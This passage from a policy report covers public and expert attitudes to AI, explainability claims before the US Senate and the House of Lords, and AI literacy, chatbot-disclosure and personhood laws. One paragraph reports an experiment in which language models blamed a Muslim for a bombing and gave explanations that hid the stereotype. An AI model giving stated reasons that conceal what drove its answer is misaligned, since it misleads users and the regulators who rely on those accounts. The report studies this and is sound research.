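| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first two kinds of rating by about half a point each and did not change the third. Part of the increase could come from people repeating what they had just heard, but the overall effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video. Even after watching it, the companion group did not think that chatbots have rich emotional lives, since an average of 2.15 is still near the bottom of the scale.

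The mechanical explanation did not clearly change what people thought about the models' minds. People who had watched no video already gave low ratings for emotions, so those ratings had little room to fall. Their ratings for cognitive abilities were higher, but the explanation did not lower those either. This need not mean the teaching failed, because the cognitive abilities included "doing computations", and someone who learns how a language model works has no reason to deny that it computes.

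People who watched the machine video did feel more positive about language models than people who watched nothing (4.98 compared with 4.48 out of 7) and more confident that they could get the models to do what they wanted (5.15 compared with 4.70). This is some experimental support for the old hope that explaining a technology makes people like it more. But the tool video, which explained much less about the mechanism, raised confidence at least as much, so a clear and friendly video may be enough.

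Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and got the same effect on beliefs about minds. This time people also answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, the fictional chatbot that Kim and colleagues had used. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contained a contradiction. The videos had no clear effect on how often people agreed with Theta, which was between 74% and 77% of the time in every group.

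The one exception was when Theta contradicted itself. People in general accepted its answer 62% of the time, but those who had watched the machine video accepted it 57% of the time. Learning about the mechanism seems to have made them slightly more alert to contradictions, but not necessarily more accurate. Theta's self-contradicting answers were right as often as they were wrong, so a suspicious reader would have rejected good answers along with bad ones.

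Using the chatbot also reduced some of the videos' effect. Among people who saw the companion video, those who rated Theta's cognitive capacities after working with it rated them at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who gave their ratings before the task. A short session with an unreliable chatbot may teach people things that a video about chatbots does not, although a drop of that size in one subgroup is weak evidence.

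Participants in these experiments did not say what they wanted the government to do. Hou and colleagues asked about safety testing and loss of control, but describing AI in human-sounding terms left opinions largely unchanged. Perhaps the companion video had more effect than Hou's edited articles because it changed the whole message, not just the verbs. Or perhaps beliefs about a chatbot's mind are easier to change than opinions about society. The two experiments measured different things, so either explanation could be true.

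Bullock and colleagues cite an experiment by Heinrich and Witko (2024), which found that presenting AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. This fits the contextual model, which predicts that the same message will affect people differently depending on what they know. But the researchers randomly assigned the message, not the knowledge, so something else about the more knowledgeable people might explain why it worked on them.

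### The gap between experts and the public

If knowledge strongly changed attitudes, people who build and study AI should think very differently from everyone else, and on some questions they do. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 people who had written for or presented at AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts were also more likely to think AI would benefit them personally (76% versus 24%).

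The gap between experts and the public disappeared on regulation. A little under 60% of each group worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had found the same thing in 2021. On a five-point scale, their AI students supported using AI by more than a point more than the public did, but the two groups' support for government regulation differed by 0.02 points. The students also supported seeing AI "carefully managed" more strongly than the public did. Experts' support for regulation is a problem for anyone who tells legislators that the public wants it only because people know less than experts.

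The remaining gap is in optimism, 39 points in Pew's figures, and knowledge is only one possible explanation. Another is sex, because experts are mostly men. Among Pew's experts, 63% of the men expected a positive effect, but only 36% of the women did. If half of the experts had been women, as in the general public, about 50% would have been optimistic, and the gap would have shrunk to about 33 points. Technical ignorance is unlikely to explain the difference between the men and the women, since all of them had published or presented on AI. But the women were still twice as likely as the public to be optimistic, so sex can't be the main explanation for the gap between experts and the public.

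Money and position are another possible explanation. The students whom O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed had higher incomes than the public and were more likely to work in jobs that AI might improve. In the seven-country study, the preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 percentage points weaker among well-educated, well-paid managers and professionals than among people with none of those advantages. Most of these managers and professionals presumably had no special knowledge of how AI works, yet they leaned the same way as AI experts. This suggests that part of the experts' optimism comes from belonging to a group that has usually benefited from new technology.

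The evidence is mixed for the harsher argument that experts persuade themselves AI is good because it pays their wages. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found the students much more positive than the public about self-driving cars and the automation of work, which both bring their profession plenty of business. But the students thought slightly worse than the public did of recommendation systems, which choose what people see on social media and shopping sites and are just as lucrative. Wages alone would not explain that pattern, but knowledge might, since people who have studied recommendation systems know what they optimise for. Values might also explain it, because the students were less individualistic, less sceptical of technology and less averse to risk than the public, and somewhat more egalitarian.

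The students generally distinguished more between uses of AI. They strongly backed it in medical diagnosis and were wary of it in weapons and predictive policing, while the public gave fairly similar answers about every use. This fits Bauer and colleagues' claim that knowledge affects the quality of an attitude more than its direction. It is also probably the best argument in these surveys for teaching people about AI, because a public that wanted strict rules for police software and light ones for spam filters would be more useful to a legislator than one that felt vaguely uneasy about both.

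Nobody has measured how much of the remaining gap is due to knowledge. Comparing experts only with members of the public who have the same income, sex and values would rule out some of the other explanations, but people who already like AI are more likely to choose a career in it, and adjusting for income won't correct for that. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed their students at the end of the course. Asking the same questions on the first day as well, and also asking them of similar students taking a different course, would have shown whether a term of studying AI changes students' views of it.

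## Claims about explainability in legislative debates

Researchers seldom test what legislators know about language models, but legislators publish their speeches, reports and bills, and the letters lobbyists send them often become public. Anyone can search these documents for false beliefs about models and for rules that depend on them. The best-documented cases concern explainability, the ability to give a person a true and usable reason for a system's output.

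### Senator Schumer asks for reasons

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the US Senate, proposed a framework for AI legislation based on security, accountability, democratic foundations and explainability. In the speech, published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he called explainability one of the thorniest issues in AI and perhaps the most important. He said anyone who got a surprising answer should be able to ask why the system chose it "over some other answer that could have also been a possibility". Under his proposal, companies would have to reply in simple terms and tell the user where the answer came from.

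Schumer knew that explaining AI systems' answers was difficult. He called AI a "black box" and said that even experts did not always know why a system gave a particular answer. He also refused to make companies reveal their algorithms, because he regarded them as valuable property that foreign adversaries could exploit. He thought the average person did not need to know a system's inner workings. He wanted companies to invent a way to tell people why a system gave an answer without revealing those workings.

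A company can usually name a source when a chatbot has searched the web, but not when the model has answered from its weights alone. It is much harder to explain why the model gave one answer rather than another. The imaginary chatbot gives "Canberra" a probability of 80% and "Sydney" 15%. If it tells a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the last step in the explanation is that the software drew a token at random and got Sydney. No user would be satisfied with that. She would want to know why the model gave Sydney 15%, which researchers can seldom explain.

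### What researchers could explain in 2023

Himabindu Lakkaraju, a computer scientist at Harvard, told Time magazine that there were "gaps between what the policymakers think we can do and the technical realities". The gaps were smallest for the simpler systems that lenders, employers and courts already used. Researchers had built tools that could show a rejected loan applicant which factors had counted most against her.

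Even these tools often contradict one another. For example, suppose a lender adds a tenth of an applicant's credit score to her income in thousands of dollars, and approves her if the total is at least 100.

| Applicant | Credit rating | Income | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman who wants an explanation | 550 | $35,000 | 90 | Refused |
| The average applicant | 570 | $60,000 | 117 | Approved |
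| The most similar successful applicant | 650 | $35,000 | 100 | Approved |

A tool that compares the rejected applicant with the average applicant will attribute her rejection to her income, which put her 25 points behind, because her credit rating put her only two points behind. A tool that compares her with the most similar successful applicant will attribute it to her credit rating, since their incomes are the same. Both explanations are true, and they differ even though the lender's whole formula fits in one sentence. A law that requires "an explanation" would still have to specify which comparison she is entitled to.

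Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, was optimistic about explaining simple systems. He said that people who worked with these systems had learned which explanation tool suited which system, and that Congress should demand explainability and leave the methods to developers.

Time reported that the existing tools failed for language models. The obvious alternative is to ask the chatbot for its reasons, which researchers from New York University, Anthropic and the AI company Cohere had tried. They told models that a Christian and a Muslim had both run from the scene of a bombing, and asked who had probably planted the bomb. The models tended to choose the Muslim, although the story gave no reason to suspect one man over the other, and their explanations did not mention the stereotype. A company might have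 offered such an explanation to comply with Schumer's proposal, giving the user a plausible reason in simple language but no sign of the bias.

Other researchers were trying to study how models work internally. OpenAI had used GPT-4 to label the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 and found one that seemed to respond to the idea of doing things right. Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab, likened the use of such tools to reading tea leaves. Interpretability methods have improved since then, but researchers still cannot explain most individual answers from a large model.

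Hooker expected a general explainability law either to stifle innovation, because no company with a language model could comply, or to go largely unenforced, as she thought parts of Europe's data protection law did. Schumer hoped for a technical solution that would avoid both outcomes.

### From a demand to "if and when"

None of these things happened, because Congress never passed the requirement. Schumer and three colleagues held nine "AI Insight Forums" in the autumn of 2023, which more than 150 experts attended. The seventh covered explainability, transparency, copyright and other intellectual property in three hours. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer still demanded that users know where an answer came from, but he no longer asked why the system had chosen it over another. His first conclusion afterwards, in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), concerned protection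 for artists and writers, which might include making companies disclose their training data.

Some witnesses wanted a different kind of scrutiny. OpenMined's *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* argued that outside parties needed to verify the safety of AI systems. People can attempt this without knowing the reason for every answer a system gives.

In May 2024 the four senators, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a roadmap for legislation. They encouraged committees to explore "if and when an explainability requirement may be necessary", and suggested case-by-case rules for high-risk uses. They wrote that an opaque system may be unacceptable where existing law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system operates. They also listed explainability among the subjects that should receive research funding. For the wider dangers of AI, they relied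 mainly on testing what systems can do, and asked committees to determine when the law should require testing before release.

The policy writer Dean Ball thought even this might be too much to expect. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, he compared neural networks to markets and crystals, which have an order that nobody designed. He borrowed the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them. If language models are like this, there may be no short, accurate explanation of how a model reached an answer, and a model that people could fully explain might have to be weaker. Ball concluded that rules requiring "perfect explainability" will age badly.

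The senators had not asked for perfection, however, and a useful explanation leaves out most of the process. A doctor can tell a patient that an infection caused his fever without tracing every molecule, and a loan applicant mainly needs to know what would have changed the decision. Ball's view of the limits of interpretability is also a conjecture, and he admitted that the field had advanced faster than he had expected. He may be right that some of what a model does will never have a rational explanation, but it is still unclear how much a regulator could learn from the rest.

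It is hard to say that Schumer held a misconception, since he described the difficulty accurately. At most, he was too hopeful about how soon companies could overcome it. His hope put explainability on the Senate's agenda but did not change the law. The experts may deserve some credit for the retreat, but the documents do not prove it, because the roadmap is tentative about nearly everything and Congress passed no comprehensive AI law from the other three parts of his framework either.

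### The firm that declared the black box open

In November 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz sent President Biden an open letter defending open-source AI. The firm acknowledged that supporters of safety rules often call AI models black boxes, but claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", ensuring "the integrity of open-source code models". It put the same sentence in its written evidence to a House of Lords committee (LLM0114).

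Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, also made the claim to the Senate, as a witness at Schumer's forum on AI risk on 6 December. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he wrote that recent advances "have now solved this problem". Neither his sentence nor the letter's identified the advances.

Casado's argument depended on the claim, because he compared open-source software to peer review, in which thousands of people can read the code, find its flaws and repair them. The comparison works for ordinary programs, which are written in languages that programmers can read. But a company that releases a language model publishes billions of weights, and a volunteer could study them for years without noticing that the model gives dangerous medical advice. If models are still black boxes, publishing one does not expose its flaws the way publishing ordinary code does.

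Part of the argument holds without the claim. People who have a model's weights can test it, retrain it and study its internals without the company's permission. The groups that reduced the censorship in DeepSeek-R1 could do so because they had its weights. This is a good reason to give researchers access to models, but it does not guarantee that an open model is safe.

The signatories of the letter to Biden included Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a web page by the If Anyone Builds It campaigners, who consider advanced AI extremely dangerous, also lists the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's leading AI scientist.

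Researchers who study the insides of models rejected the claim. Neel Nanda, who leads this work at Google DeepMind, said that almost anyone in machine learning should have known it was false, and that it was not "within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a hostile article about the firm's lobbying, quotes him calling the claim "massively against the scientific consensus".

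Casado later conceded, when pressed, that the statement was false. Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". According to If Anyone Builds It, neither the firm nor the signatories seem to have told either government about the mistake. Carmack's answer suggests that some signatories cared about open-source software and signed a technical claim they had not considered. A legislator who saw LeCun's name could easily have taken the letter as expert testimony on interpretability.

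### Did anyone act on the claim?

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee did not adopt the claim that the "black box" problem had been solved. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), explains that people typically call a model's process a "black box" because they cannot always trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. The committee listed this among the reasons it was unclear how quickly organisations should use language models in high-stakes work. It expected interpretability to improve within three years, which suggests that it considered the problem unsolved.

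The committee cited Andreessen Horowitz on other matters, including the danger that large AI companies would use fear of AI to win rules that shut out competitors. It also warned that officials who lack technical knowledge may come to depend on a narrow group of private experts. The committee had some protection from this because it heard 41 expert witnesses, had a professor of computer science as its adviser, and read more than 900 pages of evidence, of which the one false sentence was a small part.

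The firm got part of what it wanted on policy. The committee asked the government to make competition an explicit aim and to avoid stifling low-risk open models, though not to favour open models over closed ones. It also called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models. Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI* reports that the committee's chair, Tina Stowell, later urged ministers to avoid policies that limit open-source AI. She was concerned about smaller firms and competition, which don't depend on whether anyone can read a model's weights.

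Events in Washington were similar. After the forum where Casado made his claim, Schumer said in another *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) that the open-source community could help make AI safer, but only if the leading developers changed their approach. Five months later, he and his colleagues still wrote of "black boxes" in their roadmap. According to Fortune, the Commerce Department advised the White House in July 2024 that open models needed no restrictions for the time being. Andreessen Horowitz had wanted this result, but nothing connects it to the false sentence. The department could have reached the same conclusion because it saw little evidence of harm so far, or because it valued competition.

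Lobbyists presented a false claim to legislators, but no law followed from it. The claim changed the debate for a few weeks, mainly because it gave the firm's critics something to quote.

The firm's claims about a bill's text may have spread further. In 2024 it campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill on the risks of the most expensive models. According to Lovely, the firm said that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly cause certain harms, when the bill required only "reasonable assurance". It also said that an emergency shutdown rule would destroy open-source AI, although the bill did not require developers to keep control of copies no longer in their possession. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist whose company the firm had invested in, repeated the shutdown claim in an opinion piece for a business magazine. Nancy Pelosi cited Li when she opposed the bill, and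 OpenAI then cited Pelosi.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, though nobody can show that these claims decided the outcome. A politician could have corrected them by reading the bill, without knowing anything about neural networks. A legislator's most serious errors in a debate about AI may be about the law.

### What companies know and do not publish

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that companies use the black box problem as an excuse to withhold information. *When the "Black Box Problem" Becomes the Default Message* summarises "Algorithmic Agnotology", a 2026 talk by Alondra Nelson, a sociologist of science and technology. Agnotology is the study of how people produce and maintain ignorance. Nelson argues that the industry blurs the difference between what nobody can know about AI and what companies know but don't disclose, such as unpublished research, the results of attempts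 to make a model misbehave, and records of how people use it. Companies also publish some safety information only on the day they release a model, too late for outsiders to object.

Eryk Salvaggio makes a related case in *The Black Box Myth* (Tech Policy Press, 2025). He agrees with Amodei about the workings of connected neurons, but thinks that talk of black boxes helps to sell ordinary products by making them seem sublime. He also thinks it draws attention away from people whom AI already harms and toward imagined future systems. He recalls that when activists first complained about black boxes, they meant that banks would not say what data their loan software used. A company can publish its training data, its standing instructions to the chatbot and the changes it makes to users' text without understanding a single neuron. If the public does not know these things, he writes, that is "just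 a policy decision."

The distinction is easy to apply to questions that a legislator might ask.

| Question | Can the company answer it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| What text did you train the model on? | Largely | A duty to disclose |
| What standing instructions does the chatbot receive? | Yes | A duty to disclose |
| What went wrong in your safety tests? | Yes | Disclosure, or an outside auditor |
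| How often does it give a wrong drug dose? | Yes, if somebody measures it | Testing |
| Why did it give this patient this answer? | Usually only in part | Research |

"Nobody understands these systems" is a fair reply to the last question, but using it to answer the other four is evasive. An Anthropic researcher told Lawfare that a model is a little like a horse, which may stop for reasons its rider can't discover. Even when a developer can't explain a model's behavior, it can still say how it trained the model and what harm the model is known to have caused.

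People who worry about opacity reply that publishing everything a company knows would not remove it. Amodei argues that researchers who cannot see a model's mechanisms cannot reliably predict harmful behavior that its makers never intended, so they struggle to rule it out. The same opacity makes it hard to find conclusive evidence of the danger, and therefore hard to persuade anyone to act. Amodei's company sells such models and studies their internal workings, so he has an interest in how people see the problem. But the researchers who answered Andreessen Horowitz, including some at a rival company, agreed with him that the problem was unsolved.

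Salvaggio also overstates how much is known. He writes that what appears most often in the training data appears most often in a model's text. This never fully explained what an assistant writes, and it explains even less now that developers train models more heavily with rewards. Companies may also have good reasons for some of their secrecy. For example, a full list of the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals as much as regulators.

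Neither critic shows that talk of black boxes has stopped a particular law. According to the summary, Nelson claims that companies have succeeded in shaping how the public thinks about AI's risks and who should deal with them. To test this, a researcher would need a case in which legislators dropped a disclosure rule because they believed that companies had nothing to disclose. Recent legislation suggests that many legislators do not believe this.

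### What laws and bills now require

The main laws and proposals since Schumer's speech demand less knowledge of a model's insides than he did.

| Law or proposal | Main requirement | Does compliance depend on reading the model's insides? |
|---|---|---|
| Schumer's speech, 2023 | A simple reason for each answer, and its source | Yes, for the reason |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | An explanation of certain serious decisions | Sometimes |
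| US AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, proposed in 2026 | Facts about training, testing and limits | No |
| Three proposals in Congress, late 2026 | Evaluations, with a power to block dangerous models | No |

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation. It applies only to decisions that seriously affect someone and rely on a system the Act lists as high-risk, such as one that judges creditworthiness or sorts job applications, so it does not cover a chatbot's answer that a user merely dislikes. A person who thinks such a decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI system's role and the "main elements of the decision".

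A bank with a simple scoring formula can comply by saying that software produced the score, that an employee confirmed the refusal, and that income and credit rating were the main elements. A bank that has a language model read each application and write an assessment can describe the model's role, but for the main elements it may have only the reasons the model wrote, which often omit something that influenced the model. The applicant could then receive a clear letter that leaves out the real cause. The drafters avoided Schumer's demand for a reason behind every answer, but Article 86 still works well only if the organisation knows why it made its decision. This is not quite a misconception in the law, since most of the systems the drafters had in mind were simpler, but it could become one in practice if courts accept a model's own account as the explanation.

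American legislators have turned towards disclosure. On 26 March 2026, three members of the House of Representatives from both parties introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters that either pose significant risks, have more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, or took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, would write rules requiring their developers to publish the sources of the training data, the model's purpose, its known limitations, its evaluation results and the safeguards that apply in fields such as health care. Fully open-source models would be exempt. Which models qualify depends on what "fully" means, because a developer can release a model's weights and keep its training data secret.

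Don Beyer, one of the sponsors, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) that he did not want companies to give away their "secret sauce", but did want some insight into how they train and test their models. That is close to what Salvaggio asks for, and developers know or can find out every item. A California law of September 2025 already requires large developers to publish comparable reports. Companies have a reason to accept a federal version, since one national rule would be easier to follow than several state ones. One policy analyst told Bloomberg Government that the bill seemed more about creating new grounds for lawsuits than about transparency. A former chief technologist of the Commission thought companies might be wary of letting it write the rules while critics accuse it of politicisation.

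So the bill rests on a hope that people will use what companies publish, not on a false belief about models. Beyer expects disclosure to help users decide whether to trust a model for a given purpose, which is a version of the deficit model. Few people will read an account of training data before they ask a chatbot about a rash, though journalists, researchers and hospital buyers might read it for them. Even they could learn less than they need. For example, developers would have to list the languages a model supports, but such a list would not have revealed the trouble with Nepali at the Ohio emergency centre.

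By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that rely on evaluation, none of which had become law. The AI policy publication Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder and would set no binding federal safety standards.

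A regulator can test whether a model helps people attack computer networks without knowing how the model does it. These proposals could therefore work even if Ball is right and nobody ever fully explains a large model. They also make the old dispute less important, since legislators who disagree about whether anyone can see how a model works could still vote for testing.

But legislators can also misjudge the limits of testing. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without one dangerous reply. If the tests are a fair sample of real use, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in a thousand (3 divided by the number of tests). At ten million conversations a day, that would still allow up to 10,000 dangerous replies a day. Real use will also include requests that no tester thought of. Amodei's argument is strongest here, because evidence about a model's mechanisms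 might reveal a danger that no test had triggered. Interpretability could then support a decision to release or block a model well before it could explain every answer to every user.

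## Laws on AI literacy, chatbot disclosure and AI personhood

Some AI laws are aimed at what people believe about AI. The European Union requires companies to teach their staff about AI. California requires some chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and a few other American states have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. Lawmakers assumed that some people would otherwise be wrong about what AI is. That is sometimes true, although the bills' sponsors made the clearest errors in the legislative records.

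### Europe's duty to train employees

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers companies that develop AI systems and organisations that use them in their work. The original text required both to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy", given what the staff already knew and whom the system would affect. The Act defines literacy as the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities and risks, but it sets no syllabus or exam.

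If clerks at a bank use a language model to summarise loan applications, a useful course would warn them that a summary can contain an income the applicant never stated, and that the model may invent an explanation of where the figure came from. A lecture on the history of neural networks would be much less useful, but the bank could present either as AI literacy training.

To reduce paperwork, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to replace the AI literacy duty with mere encouragement, as Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* explains. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's technology laws. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the final version to 27 July 2026. Under that version, companies must still take measures to support their employees'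 AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), which welcomed the outcome.

The change is smaller than it sounds, because "to their best extent" never amounted to a guarantee. But the duty used to be to aim for a result, and now it is to make an effort. If the bank's clerks took a course and learned nothing, the bank had a problem under the old text but probably has none under the new one.

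Article 4 shares the deficit model's assumptions that people lack knowledge, that this leads them into mistakes, and that teaching will help. It fits the modest version of the model because it doesn't assume that trained staff will like AI more. The best argument for it is that it teaches people whose mistakes can directly harm others. A clerk's false belief about an AI system can affect somebody's loan the same afternoon, without first influencing an election or a legislature. The employer also knows which system the clerk uses and what it tends to get wrong.

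The case against Article 4's training requirement is that training may change little. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a short video on how language models work raised people's confidence in using them but made them only slightly warier of self-contradictory answers. A duty to train staff can also shift responsibility to the people with the least information. The Ohio emergency centre that bought translation software needed the supplier's test results for Nepali, but Article 4 would not have obliged the supplier to provide them, because a supplier's duty to train its own staff does not extend to informing its customers.

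### Who has to say that a chatbot is not human

Disclosure laws try to correct a much simpler mistake, the belief that one is talking to a person. Article 50 of the AI Act has required notice of this kind since 2 August 2026. (The same article requires hidden marks on AI-generated content, with a deadline of 2 December for systems already on the market, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Those marks are for software to read, so they don't directly correct anyone's belief.)

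In October 2025, California's governor signed SB 243, which covers companion chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes these as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. The GUARD Act, a federal bill with sponsors from both parties, would cover chatbots more broadly. A Senate committee sent it to the full Senate in May 2026.

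| Law or bill | When people must get a notice | What the notice must convey | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious that they are dealing with AI | That they are dealing with an AI system, in no set wording | Developers of systems that interact directly with people |
| SB 243, for users in general | If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human | That the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human" | Operators of companion chatbots available in California |
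| SB 243, for known minors | At least every three hours, besides a disclosure that they are dealing with AI | The same, with a reminder to take a break | The same operators |
| GUARD Act (proposed) | Every 30 minutes | That they are talking to a chatbot | Companies that offer chatbots to Americans |

European rules require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI unless that is obvious, while California requires companies to tell adults only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025) notes that the California law does not specify how to apply this test, and suggests that companies be cautious because users may sue. It also lists the law's exemptions, which include customer service chatbots and video game characters that can discuss only the game.

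California State Assembly's *SB 243* summarises an earlier draft that required a notice to every user at the start and every three hours after that. The final law kept the repeated reminders only for minors. An adult who talks to a companion app for two hours would get about four reminders under the GUARD Act, but possibly none under SB 243, since someone who downloads an app sold as an "AI companion" is unlikely to be misled about what it is.

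### Do reminders work?

Few chatbot users seem to believe that they are talking to a person, which is the mistake these notices correct. Only 6% of adults in the Searchlight poll thought that a person writes a chatbot's replies. A notice is more useful when people did not choose to talk to a machine, such as when they get a call from a cloned voice or unknowingly chat with software on a dating site.

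Attachment is a different problem, because people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know what it is. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleague Celeste Campos-Castillo argued this in an opinion paper in February 2026. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius calls it a mistake to assume that mandatory reminders will do much for people who "knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation".

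The two researchers also think that reminders could do harm. Someone who turns to a chatbot because she is lonely may feel worse each time she is reminded that it is not a person. A reminder in a less emotional conversation, such as one about a recipe, would probably do no harm. Campos-Castillo mentions a young person whose last message before dying by suicide expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. The message suggests that knowing a chatbot is not human does not always weaken the attachment, but it is not evidence that a reminder contributed to the death.

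This argument about the possible effects of reminders is not based on measurements of those effects. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. The obvious study would randomly assign regular users of a companion app to frequent, occasional or no reminders, then track their loneliness and hours of use for some months. Legislators chose intervals of 30 minutes and three hours without such results.

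In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues showed people a video about how language models work, and it did not clearly change what they thought about the models' minds. A one-line disclosure notice contains far less information, so there is little reason to expect it to have much effect. But the viewers were not judging a companion they had grown attached to, so the result may not hold for a teenager who talks to one every night.

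The Office of Rep. Blake Moore (2026), a sponsor of the House version of the GUARD Act, cites a report suggesting that adolescents may struggle to tell a chatbot's simulated empathy from real human understanding. The worry is reasonable, but the bill's notice that a chatbot is not human doesn't quite address it, because a teenager can accept that and still believe the chatbot understands him. A notice that read "this chatbot does not understand you" would address the worry directly, but unlike the sponsors' wording, it would take a side in the unresolved dispute over whether chatbots understand people.

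People are entitled to know whether they are dealing with a person, and this is a better defence of disclosure than its effect on attachment. They are likewise entitled to know that a newspaper article is an advertisement, even if they enjoy reading it just as much. On this view, a single notice at the start is easy to justify, because it is little trouble and prevents a deception. Repeating it every half hour needs some evidence of benefit, since the user already has the information.

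Critics of the GUARD Act object more to its ban on AI companions for minors, and the age checks for every user that this would require, than to its disclosure notice. Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* argues that adults would have to prove their identity to use an ordinary chatbot, and that the bill raises free speech problems. The privacy objection is serious, but Congress could meet it by dropping the age checks and keeping the notice.

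Legislators can also restrict what a chatbot does instead of informing its user. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Senior Chatbot Protection Act* (2026), would require notices at "reasonably regular intervals" and forbid a chatbot to claim falsely that it is human. New York has gone further for children. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the state's governor signed a law in October 2026 prohibiting a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" in conversations with anyone under 18. The ban takes effect on 1 January and includes suggesting that the chatbot is real. The state's attorney general can sue for damages or have the chatbot shut down. Such a ban can protect children who ignore on-screen notices, if the company can train the behaviour out of its model.

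### A tree, an orangutan and a robot brothel

Personhood laws concern whether AI can be a legal person, which is anything that can hold rights and duties under the law. Corporations and cities are legal persons, although nobody thinks they have feelings, and New Zealand has given the same status to a river. A legislature can therefore deny personhood to AI without taking a view on whether AI is conscious.

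Idaho was the first state to rule out personhood for AI. Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2022) also denies it to animals other than humans, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". The governor signed the law on 31 March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so it can hardly have been a response to what people believed about chatbots. Its sponsor, the Republican representative Tammy Nichols, wanted to stop campaigners from winning rights for rivers and farm animals, and said the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her.

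Liebman (2026) reviewed the recordings of the hearings for *Legislating Nonpersonhood*. Nichols's first draft of the Idaho bill said "animals" instead of "nonhuman animals", so it would have covered humans. It could also have covered corporations, which are arguably inanimate objects. She corrected both problems within days. When colleagues asked what harm personhood had done elsewhere, she gave examples that Liebman found to be wrong.

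| What Nichols told the committee | What Liebman found |
|---|---|
| A tree had received personhood and owned a house | By local legend, an owner in Athens, Georgia, deeded an oak to itself with the land within eight feet; no court has ever ruled on it |
| An orangutan brought her personhood with her to Florida under an agreement | An Argentine appeal court had already cancelled her status as a person, and no such agreement exists |
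| A planned robot brothel in Texas was about to give its robots workers' rights | Nobody seems to have proposed any rights for them, and Houston banned the business |

The committee sent the bill on, and it passed the House 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5. This is one of the better-documented cases of a law following a hearing in which people expressed false beliefs. But those beliefs concerned property deeds and Argentine courts rather than how AI works, and the law probably did not depend on them. Nichols conceded that nobody was seeking such rights in Idaho and called the bill "proactive". Legislators who wanted to protect farming from lawsuits had a reason to vote for it even if all three stories were false.

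Utah followed with *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Legislature, 2024), a statute that forbids any government body, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, bodies of water, plants, weather, astronomical objects and several other things. The sponsor, Walt Brooks, told the House that "a person is a person, and a tree is not". He accused campaigners of wanting to call elephants human beings, which confuses a legal status with a species. A senator who supported him denied that corporations are legal persons, though they are under Utah's code.

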